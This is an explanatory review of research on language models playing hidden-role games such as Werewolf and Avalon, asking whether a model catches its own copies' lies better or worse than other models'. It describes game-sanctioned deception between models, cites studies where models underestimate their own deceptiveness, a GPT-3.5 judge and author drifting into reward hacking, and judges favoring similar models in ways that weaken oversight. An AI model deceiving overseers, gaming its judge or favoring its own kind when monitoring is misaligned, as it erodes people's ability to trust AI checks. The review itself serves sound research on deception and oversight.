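# Same-model and cross-model play in hidden-role games between language models

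## What is being asked, and how do hidden-role games test it?

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly belong to one side and lie about it, while the majority tries to identify them. Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon are the best-known examples. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models play these games, mostly to compare how well the models deceive, persuade and reason about other players. The players in a game may all be copies of one model, or they may be models from several companies. The question is whether a model catches the lies of its own copies more often than the lies of other models, less often, or about as often.

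Suppose Alice is an ordinary villager on the first day of a game of Werewolf. Bob has just claimed to be the seer, a villager who can look up another player's role at night, and has accused Charlie of being a werewolf. Bob is actually the werewolf, and Alice has to vote. The same model writes Alice's and Bob's messages, but Alice's prompt doesn't mention this. Bob's story is close to the one Alice would have invented in his place, so she could find it convincing or recognize it as a lie.

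The scene is invented, but its setup matches a real experiment. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games of Avalon with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as every player, under names such as Alice, Bob and Charlie.

### The games

The rules of Werewolf vary, and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version on Kaggle's public platform for matches between language models. A moderator secretly deals eight roles: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four plain villagers. The werewolves know each other, and nobody else knows anyone's role. At night the doctor picks a player to protect, the seer picks a player and learns their role, and the werewolves agree on a victim. In the morning the moderator announces who died and their role. The survivors then speak in turn for at most two rounds and vote to exile one player, whose role the moderator also reveals.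 A tied vote exiles nobody. The village wins once both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

Mafia is the same game with gangsters instead of werewolves and, usually, a detective instead of the seer. Some versions give the villagers less information. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games for language models, includes a six-player Werewolf in which a dead player's role stays secret, so the villagers get no confirmation that the previous day's vote was right.

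In Avalon, no players are eliminated. In the five-player version that Ellawela mostly used, three good players face two evil players, who know each other's roles. The group attempts up to five missions, also called quests. For each mission, a leader proposes a team of two or three, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. If the group rejects four proposals in a row, the fifth goes ahead without approval. The team members then secretly play a success or a fail card. Good players must play success, evil players may play either, and one fail card makes the mission fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at which good player is Merlin, who has known from the start who the evil players are. Evil wins if the guess is correct, and good wins if it is not. Merlin therefore has to hide information too, guiding the other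 good players without seeming to know too much.

In all these games, an informed minority (the deceiving side) plays against an uninformed majority (the detecting side). A player can deceive without saying anything false. For example, an evil player in Avalon can play success on the early missions to earn trust, then sabotage a later one. Ellawela found this strategy in 9 of 12 games where GPT-5.1 had a medium or high reasoning budget, and in 27 of 76 other five-player games where the budget was low.

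Avalon also gives players much more hard evidence than Werewolf does. If a team of two in Avalon returns a fail card, at least one of them is evil, whatever anyone says. He et al. removed the discussion phase from Werewolf and from The Resistance, the game Avalon is a variant of. The spies' win rate in The Resistance rose from 59% to 70%, and the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. Werewolf is probably the better test of whether one player believes another, because its villagers have little to go on besides what players say.

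### Copies, families and providers

Two copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set by training. The weights give both copies the same habits, such as their favorite phrasings, their timing when playing the seer, and their sense of what a guilty player sounds like. But each copy has its own role and private information, and reads only the messages that the rules let it see. A werewolf can alert its copy among the villagers only through public messages, which every player reads. Models also choose each word partly at random, so even two copies with identical prompts would usually write different things.

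Players need not know which of the others are their copies. He and colleagues' in-game prompt template gives each player its name, the rules, its goal, its secret, the messages so far and its available actions, but not which models the other players are. A model is told that each player was "an independent instance of you" only afterwards, when it reads transcripts of games it played against itself and writes advice for later games. With an in-game prompt like this, a model can treat a copy differently only because of what the copy writes and does.

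"Same model" is a narrower comparison than "same family" or "same provider". Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, which both play in SocialGym, have different weights and very different sizes, but they belong to one family because Alibaba trained them as one series. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini share a provider, OpenAI, but come from different generations, and outsiders cannot tell how much of their training is shared. An effect of identical weights should be strongest between copies of the same model and weaker within a family, while a preference for one company's style could extend to all of that company's models.

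Published work uses these terms loosely. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), an early tournament between Google's and OpenAI's models, counted everything from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o as one family. Under the stricter usage, that is a grouping by provider.

### Who sits at the table

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "deal" to mean a game's starting configuration of roles and models. Researchers fill the seats in three ways, and the choice determines which comparisons they can make.

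The simplest design puts one model in every seat, as Ellawela did, so that every liar faces its own copies. This design provides no other liar for comparison, and its win rates depend heavily on the rules. To find a balanced game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats under pseudonyms, for 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 56.7% under the rules they adopted. The weights on both sides stayed the same throughout, so neither number should be taken as a measure of how well Gemini catches Gemini.

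Another way is to give each team its own model, so that, for example, GPT-4o plays both werewolves and Qwen3-32B plays the whole village. A full schedule of such games forms a grid, with the liars' models as rows, the judges' models as columns, and same-model games on the diagonal. The SocialGym tournament by He and colleagues left out same-model games, so its diagonal is empty. Bailis and colleagues ran five same-model games for each model. They report that all models but GPT-3.5 had win rates between 40% and 60% in these games, which means two or three wins out of five. Five games per model were enough for their purpose, a rough check that the rules favored neither side, but are far too few to show a same-model effect.

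Team seating has another weakness for this question. In a cross-model game, every werewolf writes in one style and every villager in another, so a villager can find the werewolves by style without catching anyone in a lie. Bailis and colleagues thought this happened when Gemini 1.5 Pro met GPT-4. To them, both models seemed good at spotting the other team by its style, and the Gemini villagers seemed suspicious of GPT-4's long, formal messages. This impression comes from ten games. If it holds more widely, villagers would do worse against their own copies because they couldn't use style to tell the teams apart, and on the grid that would look the same as a blind spot.

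Mixing models at a table removes the problem, because style no longer reveals which side a player is on. But if every seat has a different model, no model ever judges a copy of itself, and researchers can only test how it judges models from the same family or provider, such as GPT-5.2 judging GPT-5 mini. In the *Game Arena* Werewolf tournament, which had 31,472 games between eight models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues assigned models seat by seat and allowed repeats, so copies could share a table. When a villager and one of the two werewolves are the same model and the other werewolf is a different one, an analyst could check which werewolf the villager suspects more. This comparison holds the judge and most of the conversation fixed, but it still needs a statistical correction for skill, because one werewolf may simply be the better liar.

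### What counts as catching a liar

The winner is the easiest result to record, but it is a poor measure of detection. Suppose that on the first night the seer happens to look up Charlie, a werewolf. In the morning the seer announces this, Charlie has no good answer, and the village exiles Charlie. On the second night the doctor protects the seer from the remaining werewolf's attack, and the seer looks up Eve, who is that werewolf. The village exiles Eve and wins. The villagers won without seeing through any deception, because they believed the first player who claimed to know something and that player happened to be honest.

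Bailis and colleagues simulated an extreme form of this using simple rules instead of language models. When the seer announced every werewolf it found and the villagers trusted the seer blindly, the village won every game. When nobody exchanged information, the village won 1.2% of 100,000 games. Blind trust works perfectly as long as no werewolf claims to be the seer. Language models played in much the same way in the pilot games for *Game Arena*. The seer revealed its role immediately and the doctor protected the seer every night, so the final rules forbid the doctor to protect the same player two nights in a row.

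Winning also depends on several skills at once, so a villager that identifies the werewolf but persuades nobody still loses. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats saying something credible, choosing a useful action and inferring what others conceal as separate objectives. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) likewise separates reading the other players from influencing them.

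Vote accuracy comes closer. He and colleagues count a villager's vote as correct if it names a living werewolf, and compare the results with random voting. If two of the five other living players are werewolves, a random vote names one 40% of the time. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini voted for a werewolf 77% of the time. Villagers played by Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, did so only 16% of the time, well below chance, perhaps partly because votes for dead players count as wrong. These results all come from cross-model games.

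But a player can vote correctly without spotting a lie. In the replays without discussion, the seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, while the accuracy of the other villagers fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting gives. Much of what looks like detection in Werewolf therefore seems to be ordinary villagers acting on what others, especially the seer, tell them. In Insider, a word-guessing game in which one player secretly knows the word, Qwen3-1.7B votes for the insider 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, even though it ranks last overall. Its players ask such bad questions that the insider usually has to guess the word itself, which makes it stand out.

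Votes are public, and players have reasons to vote with the majority. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that their two measures of voting hardly differed between strong and weak models. They explain this by saying that players settle on a common target during the discussion, so the vote reflects conformity more than private belief. A player may even vote against its own conclusion to hide its role. If so, the votes might not show that a villager privately distrusts another player running the same model.

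Researchers can get around this by asking the players in private. Bailis and colleagues had each player cast a simulated vote after every message. These votes did not affect the game, and the players did not remember them. In one debate, the seer, Ginger, exposed a werewolf, Derek, and the village split over which of them to believe. The doctor kept suspecting Ginger until another player spoke up for her. The simulated votes let an analyst see which message changed a player's mind.

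For a more detailed test, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, gave a language model the records of games between people and had it estimate the probability that each player held each role. These estimates need a baseline as much as votes do. When the model had the whole chat of a Mafia game, its best guess at the roles was right for 62% of players, compared with 68% for the paper's random baseline. Most players in Mafia are innocent, so a judge can score well by accusing very few of them.

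The narrowest measure covers one statement at a time. It helps to separate claims from suspicions, as Xu and colleagues do. A claim such as "I am Percival" (another of Avalon's good roles) is true or false depending on the role the speaker was dealt. A suspicion such as "X looks like Mafia" may be an honest mistake, and knowing everyone's role doesn't reveal whether the speaker meant it. For claims, a researcher can therefore show a judge the conversation up to that point, ask whether the speaker is lying, and know the right answer.

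The judge should see true claims as well as false ones. If only missed lies are counted, a judge that believes everything its copies say will appear to have a specific difficulty detecting their lies, and a judge that doubts everyone will appear perfect. Believing honest players is also half of the task, and models differ in how often they are believed when they tell the truth. In Bailis and colleagues' games, the villagers exiled the werewolf after 91% of the correct accusations by a GPT-4o seer, but after only 55% of those by a Gemini 1.5 Pro seer.

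## Why might a model read its own copies better, or worse?

When Bob falsely claims to be the seer, Alice has to judge a message from the same model under a different prompt. According to the insight hypothesis, this might help her. She could consider what she would say as a werewolf on the first day, and if she would claim to be the seer and accuse someone, Bob's bluff is the one she expected.

The same likeness might also hurt Alice, under the hypothesis of a shared blind spot. The model chose Bob's seer claim over the alternatives because it looked convincing, and it looks convincing to Alice for the same reasons, including the bad ones.

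A model's favor toward its own copies doesn't depend on whether they are lying. Bob writes the way Alice does, and if she trusts familiar wording, she would trust him just as much whether he is the seer or only pretending to be.

Sharing weights may also make little difference, which is the null hypothesis. Bob's role, the public record and the other players' messages may determine whether Alice believes him, in which case another company's model would do about as well as the villager in her place.

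### Four ways to seat the copies

A blind spot and own-model favor are easy to confuse because both make Alice believe Bob's lie. We can tell them apart by adding an honest rival. Suppose two players claim to be the seer, one honestly and one falsely, and a villager V has to choose between them. Each speaker may or may not be a copy of V, which gives four seatings.

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. If V believes the honest speaker with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x). Suppose the log-odds are s = 0.7 when neither speaker is a copy, so that V is right 66.8% of the time. The value of s is invented, but the resulting accuracy is realistic. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five language models judged utterances from Chinese Werewolf games with accuracies ranging from 60.8% to 70.2%.

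Favor adds b = 0.3 to the log-odds if the honest speaker is a copy and subtracts 0.3 if the liar is. When both are copies, the two terms cancel. A blind spot lowers s to 0.4 whenever the liar is a copy, whoever the honest speaker is, and insight raises s to 1.0 in the same two seatings. V then picks the honest speaker this often:

| V's copies | Null | Own-model favor | Shared blind spot | Insight |
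|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speaker | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Only the liar | 66.8% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 73.1% |
| Only the honest speaker | 66.8% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Both speakers | 66.8% | 66.8% | 59.9% | 73.1% |

If a researcher seats one lying copy among strangers, the result is 59.9% whether the model favors its copies or has a blind spot for their lies, so the researcher can't tell which is happening. Seating an honest copy as well distinguishes the two explanations.

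A game in which one model fills every seat cannot show whether V favors its own copies, because V gives the honest copy and the lying copy the same extra trust. More games like those that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran with Gemini in every seat would not help. We could tell whether V reads its copies better or worse than it reads other models only by comparing these games with games against other models.

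Team seating has a subtler problem. When one model plays the whole village, the honest speaker is always V's copy, even if the werewolves are strangers. (*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), which introduced a four-player game called Mini-Mafia, includes a sample game with this seating, in which DeepSeek V3.1 plays the detective and the villager, and Claude Sonnet 4 plays the mafioso.) Comparing same-model with cross-model games therefore compares the bottom row of the table with the row above it. Under a blind spot, accuracy is about seven points lower in the same-model games. Under favor, it is about six points lower, because villagers in the cross-model games trust the honest speaker more. Favor could therefore be mistaken for trouble with copies' lies.

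The effects can also cancel out. If V has both insight and favor at the sizes above, the log-odds for a lying copy among strangers stay at 0.7, the same value as under the null. Seating only an honest copy would reveal the favor, and seating two copies would reveal the insight.

### Predicting one's own bluff

Insight resembles simulation theory, an account of how people understand each other. *Think Twice* (2023), a paper on language models' ability to reason about other minds, describes this as first taking someone else's perspective, then answering questions as if in that person's place. A model judging its copy would seem ideally suited to this, since it can run the same weights that produced the copy's lies.

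To gain insight into a copy, the listener has to imagine having the speaker's role without knowing the speaker's private information, such as the name of a fellow werewolf. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) prompts Avalon players to take the reverse step by considering, before they speak, how players in each other role might interpret their draft.

Expecting the bluff is not enough either, because an honest seer who had found a werewolf would say nearly the same thing. Suppose Alice would write Bob's message 30% of the time as a werewolf and 60% of the time as the seer. The message should then make her trust Bob more, even if she predicted it. Knowing her own habits helps only if she can also tell her own lying from her own honesty, which is harder.

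Some evidence suggests that models can predict their own behavior. In the best-known experiment, from *Looking Inward* (2024), models fine-tuned to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts did so better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts. Without that training, most models' predictions fit their own behavior no better than they fit another model's. GPT-4o alone beat always guessing the most common answer, and it did so narrowly. Models playing Werewolf have usually had no such training.

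Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model may predict itself well just because it resembles itself. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, comparing each model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the text. Some models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Similarity between two models predicted how well one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model did not improve the match beyond that. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) similarly argues that a model that introspects should describe its own state better than another model can from the same prompt and text.

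A villager doesn't need to meet that standard. If Alice guesses a werewolf's bluff well because Bob resembles her, the guess still helps her catch him. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position in this dispute. It argues that models model themselves better than they model others, because they share their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing. For hidden-role games, the objection from Song and colleagues mainly implies that insight should decline gradually from copies to closely related models to unrelated ones, with no jump when the weights are identical.

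*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is a bigger problem for the idea that models have insight into themselves, because it tested the kind of behavior that matters in hidden-role games. Blandfort and Pawar asked models from six labs to predict how they would act in nine evaluations, including one of lying under pressure, and compared the predictions with what the models did. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test items, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. For lying under pressure, predictions made with the test items correlated at 0.20 when models were asked about themselves and 0.37 when they were asked about AI agents in general. Larger models were no better at predicting their own behavior.

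Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method closer to simulation, running a model on invented scenarios similar to the real ones instead of asking it what it would do. The correlation averaged only 0.14, but reached 0.56 in an evaluation of misaligned behavior by agents. If a model's idea of a liar mostly describes AI models in general, it should help almost as much against other models as against copies. However, these experiments predicted how often a model behaves in some way, not what it would write, and the bluffs it tends to write could be more distinctive than how often it lies.

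Models also seem to underestimate how often they would deceive. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model saw two of its own responses to the same scenario, one of which a monitor had flagged as deceptive, and predicted which it would produce. The base version of Qwen chose the deceptive one 8.8% of the time on one dataset and 31.1% on another. A fine-tuned version chose it 48.2% and 73.5% of the time. This effect may be weaker in Werewolf, where the rules tell players to lie. Even so, Alice's honest answer to "what would I do?" may not match what Bob did.

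### Fooled by the same lie

A shared blind spot can make a copy easier to fool because a werewolf chooses the lie that sounds most convincing to itself. Suppose it considers ten equally good lies, and its estimate of how convincing each one sounds has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Because the lies are equally good, the one it rates highest is the one it overrates most, by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. A copy with the same errors overrates that lie by the same amount, while an unrelated judge's errors average zero for it. If the copy's errors correlate with the werewolf's at only 0.5, the copy overrates the lie by half as much on average.

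The size of a model's blind spot for its copies' lies depends on how many lies the werewolf chooses between and on how much the model's errors as werewolf carry over when it plays a villager. A model that reasons at length about what to say may choose between many more lies than one that writes its message in a single pass.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) proposed nearly the same hypothesis about essays instead of lies. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds, using scores and comments from another copy. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, exploited the same shortcuts and moved toward a "shared adversarial example", an essay that both misjudged in the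 same way.

Pan and colleagues' controls limit how far this result applies to Werewolf. When the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores was no longer statistically significant. A copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time scored about as the humans did. So sharing the same weights was not enough to produce the gap, and the shared context seems to have mattered a great deal. In Werewolf, Alice and Bob share only the public conversation, and Bob sees Alice's replies and votes but gets no scores from her to optimize against. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues never tried a different model as judge, so they couldn't show that one would have resisted the same essays.

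*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives mixed evidence on whether a model that makes a mistake as a writer will also miss it as a judge. Tsui placed the same error either in a model's own unfinished answer or in a user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the rate of reaching the correct answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. This tendency to miss errors in its own answer should not help Bob, because Alice receives his message as someone else's.

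But Tsui had inserted those errors himself. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made on their own, even when he presented these as a user's. Tsui notes that the models may not have known the right answers.

A lie differs from both kinds of error because the liar knows it is false. The closest parallel is a test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), in which a model writes a correct answer with deliberately faulty reasoning, then judges the result in a separate call. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between writer and judge, GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.90 and GPT-5 −0.05. GPT-4o always recognized the flaw it had planted. GPT-5 either did no better than guessing or failed to plant a real flaw, and the score can't distinguish between the two. Models may therefore differ in whether they recognize their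 own deliberate falsehoods. No model judged another's faulty reasoning, so GPT-5's score doesn't show that a different model would have done better.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that models that applied concepts more consistently as writer and judge reproduced more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Insight and blind spots both require this consistency, and which one results depends on how the villager uses it. Alice repeats Bob's misjudgment of his message if she only reacts to it, but she may recognize his bluff if she first works out what she would say in his place. Asking villagers to write down a werewolf's best lie before they vote could therefore turn a blind spot into insight, and the experiment would be inexpensive to run.

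### Trust in familiar wording

Of the three mechanisms, own-model favor has the most direct evidence, nearly all of it from models that grade text. Perplexity, a common measure of familiarity, is low when a model can easily predict a text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that most of the models it tested gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so it could favor its copies because it favors predictable text in general.

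Perplexity may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the outputs that were most predictable to each judge, and still found that judges clearly preferred their own on a coding benchmark, though barely on a health benchmark. The preference was stronger when the judge recognized the output as its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges favored models that behaved like them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. If that carries over to games, we should expect Alice to give some extra trust to models closely related to Bob too.

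The example's b = 0.3 is close to the within-family effect that Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured in *Who Judges Matters*. They had models from four open families choose between pairs of responses. In all four families, a family's responses got more support from its own family's judge than from the other judges, by 0.27 to 0.30 in log-odds. No judge saw its own responses, so the effect is favor toward other models in the judge's family. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect from 0.299 to 0.116.

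Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found almost no sign that models favor their own text. He reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. After he accounted for each writer's overall appeal and each judge's general liking for model-written text, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The estimate in log-odds was 0.049. With b = 0.05, V's accuracy against a lying copy among strangers would fall only from 66.8% to 65.7%, and a researcher would need tens of thousands of games to detect the drop. The conflict with Awuni and colleagues may come from the task, since their judges compared two model-written responses, while Żatuchin's data always paired a model-written text with a human-written one.

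Żatuchin also describes a case where favor and a blind spot are impossible to separate. In an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. They favored their own passages by about 15 points. But a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the model may have chosen it for its content rather than its style. The same doubt applies to Alice when she believes Bob. Rewriting his lie in another model's words would help separate the two explanations, because it should reduce favor based on wording without removing a blind spot for the argument. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

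All this evidence is limited because the judges were choosing the better text, and nobody had told them that one of the writers was lying. Playing a werewolf may also change how a model writes. When Cui and colleagues gave six models a werewolf's identity but a villager's speaking goal, the models' language became more certain and more emotionally intense. If a lying copy sounds less familiar to Alice than an honest one, favor no longer cancels exactly when both speakers are copies. It helps the honest speaker, which would look like a little insight.

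### Role before weights

The same Chinese Werewolf games support the null hypothesis. Cui and colleagues compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers in 150 games between 12 models, with 5,404 utterances in all. After adjusting for the model and the length of the message, they found that werewolves used more words expressing certainty and, oddly, more words expressing uncertainty. So at least some signs of a werewolf are not specific to one model, and a judge could use them to read both copies and other models. But the differences are small, and Cui and colleagues did not check whether any utterance was true. There may also be other signs that only a copy would notice.

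Skill may also matter more than whether the players are the same model. *Deceptively simple*, a review of lie detection in people, cites a meta-analysis suggesting that the outcome depends more on how well the liar lies than on how well the judge detects lies. The two skills can go together. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) found that people who deceived others well in a group game were also better at detecting lies. None of these people was judging a copy of themselves, so the findings may not carry over to models that are.

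How well a language model persuades or deceives others can differ from how well it resists persuasion or detects lies. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that the most persuasive models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade, while DeepSeek was hard to persuade and only average at persuading. In the tournament by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B was a mid-table spy in The Resistance but had the lowest rating of all ten models on the side that has to find the spies. In a same-model game, a model like this would lose to its copies' lies, which would look like a blind spot for its own lies even if other models could fool it just as easily.

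Some researchers assume in their analysis that playing against a copy has no effect of its own. *Lies We Can See* (2026) pits 12 models against each other as imposters and crewmates in a game where they also see and move, and uses the same-model games to "strip out cross-model effects". That is harmless if the assumption holds, but in one of the setups imposters won 51.7% of all games and only 38% of those against their own model. Differences in skill should largely average out, since every model plays every other in both roles, and the lower win rate fits the insight explanation but neither of its rivals. However, each matchup's result is 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests two games per matchup and only 24 same-model games in total, so about three more wins would have brought the imposters up to the overall rate.

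## How can a same-model effect be told apart from a difference in skill?

In SocialGym, when GPT-5-mini played the werewolves, it won 89% of its games against villages played by other models, but only 37% against villages it played itself. This gap could be a same-model effect, with GPT-5-mini better at detecting deception by its own copies, or GPT-5-mini could simply be better than the other models at playing the village.

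GPT-5-mini's villagers may be good at catching werewolves played by any model, which makes a same-model effect hard to isolate. He and colleagues ran their tournament with ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. A single model filled every seat on a team, and no model faced itself. Each pair met six times in each hidden-role game, three times with each model as the deceivers, so every model played 27 games of Werewolf as the werewolves and 27 as the village. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 26 of their 27 games (96%), losing only once to the other nine models' werewolves.

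The win rates could also suggest the opposite conclusion, but neither conclusion is safe. Other models' werewolves won 4% of games against GPT-5-mini's village, while GPT-5-mini's own werewolves won 37%, so its villagers seem much worse at catching their copies. But the werewolf players differ between those two figures, so the gap also reflects GPT-5-mini's skill at lying. Comparing 37% with 89% changes who plays the village instead, which mixes any same-model effect with GPT-5-mini's skill at detecting.

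The 37% comes from separate self-play runs, in which one model filled every seat. He and colleagues ran these for all ten models in five hidden-role games, with 60 starting deals per model and game in most cases and 30 in the rest. Besides Werewolf and The Resistance, they used three word games. In Spyfall and Chameleon, one player has to hide that they don't know a location or word that everyone else knows. In Undercover, two players hold a slightly different word from the other four, and all six have to work out which side they are on. The deceivers won this percentage of games against their own copies:

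| Model | Werewolf | Resistance | Spyfall | Undercover | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37 | 33 | 33 | 7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 67 | 23 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 68 | 47 | 7 | 97 |
| Gemma3-27B | 50 | 93 | 23 | 17 | 93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 75 | 20 | 13 | 92 |
| Gemma3-12B | 90 | 88 | 37 | 18 | 93 |
| Gemma3-4B | 77 | 45 | 42 | 67 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73 | 48 | 32 | 45 | 100 |
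| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 | 100 | 62 | 53 | 90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58 | 15 | 30 | 57 | 93 |

None of these numbers alone shows how well a model can work out its copies' roles. Qwen2.5-3B's spies won all 60 of their Resistance games, but the model was also the worst of the ten at finding other models' spies.

*Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026), an earlier draft of the paper with seven models, argued that self-play holds capability constant, so any departure from 50% reflects the balance of the game. But a model can be much better at lying than at detecting lies, or the reverse. The later version accounts for this by attributing self-play results to both the game's balance and how well the model plays each side. Neither version allows for a separate effect of playing against a copy.

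### Subtracting the skills

We can allow for it by treating the deceivers' win rate as a sum:

win rate = game balance + liar's lying skill − judge's detecting skill + s

The last term, s, is the same-model effect, and it counts only when liar and judge are the same model. Write W(A, B) for the win rate when model A deceives model B. Each model lies once and judges once in the two same-model pairings, and does the same in the two cross-model pairings. The skills and the game balance therefore cancel in the difference, which leaves

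s = [W(A, A) + W(B, B) − W(A, B) − W(B, A)] / 2

Here are two invented sets of win rates:

| Deceivers against judges | No same-model effect | Effect of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| A against A | 50% | 55% |
| A against B | 70% | 70% |
| B against A | 30% | 30% |
| B against B | 50% | 55% |

In the column without an effect, A's werewolves do 20 points worse against A than against B, much as GPT-5-mini's did worse against GPT-5-mini. But B's werewolves also do 20 points worse against A, so the gap comes from A being harder to fool, and s = (50 + 50 − 70 − 30)/2 = 0. In the column with an effect, s = (55 + 55 − 70 − 30)/2 = 5. A positive s means that deceivers do better against their own copies, as expected from a shared blind spot, and a negative s means that they do worse, which fits insight.

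However, the term is the sum of several effects, including own-model favor and any advantage a werewolf gets from guessing what its copies in the village will believe. In team seating, it also includes the effect of style on cross-model games.

Psychologists split up people's judgments of each other in a similar way. In an example from *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019), members of small groups rated each other's leadership. The person being rated accounted for 47% of the variation and the person rating for 10%, and much of the rest was specific to the pair. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) adapts the method to proportions, which would suit win rates. According to *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), separating these parts requires each person to meet several partners and appear in both roles. The SocialGym tournament meets these conditions.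 But people can't be paired with copies of themselves, so the human designs don't cover same-model games, which researchers have to add.

In SocialGym, He and colleagues already base their Elo ratings on a sum of skills. They rate each model separately as deceiver and as detector, and the gap between two ratings gives the log-odds of a win. (*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* also combines separate skills in a formula for Mini-Mafia.) To check the ratings, He and colleagues compared each model's win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with the rates its overall rating implied. The two agreed to within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 comparisons. This suggests that skill explains most of the results between different models, although the check pools 18 games and would miss an effect specific to one pair of models in a single game such as Werewolf.

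### Estimates from the published numbers

The SocialGym paper doesn't report results for individual pairs of models, but its totals allow a rough estimate for GPT-5-mini. Werewolves won 56% of the 270 tournament games and about 58% of the games without GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini played the werewolves against other models, they won 89% of games, 31 points above that 58% baseline. When it played the village against other models, the werewolves' win rate was 55 points below the baseline. If these two differences simply add up, werewolves should win 58 + 31 − 55 = 34% of games in which GPT-5-mini plays both sides. They won 37%, so skill alone can account for the whole drop from 89%.

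For The Resistance, the ratings allow a similar estimate for all ten models. GPT-5-mini's rating as the spies is 220 points below its rating as their opponents. On the Elo scale, its spies should therefore win 1/(1 + 10^(220/400)) = 22% of games against copies of the same model, but they won 33%. Averaged over the ten models, the ratings imply that the spies should win 62% of games, and they won 63%. With this many games, the average difference could easily be off by 7 percentage points either way. The calculation also assumes that the ratings for the two sides share one scale, as the paper's comparisons between them imply.

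Some models did better than their ratings imply, and others did worse. Gemma3-27B's spies won 93% of games where the ratings imply 75%, and Qwen3-1.7B's won 15% where the ratings imply 48%. Each rating rests on only 27 games, so differences of 15 points are unsurprising. Qwen3-1.7B's 33-point gap is harder to explain by chance and might be a sign that same-model effects differ between models.

An appendix to *Social Gym and SPARTAN* does report some results by pair. For The Resistance, it contains all four cells for GPT-5 paired with each of three other models, at 30 games per cell. These are the spies' wins:

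| GPT-5 paired with | GPT-5 against itself | GPT-5 against the other | The other against GPT-5 | The other against itself | Estimate of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 14 | 14 | 10 | +2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 30 | 3 | 17 | +5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 19 | 29 | 4 | 9 | −8 points |

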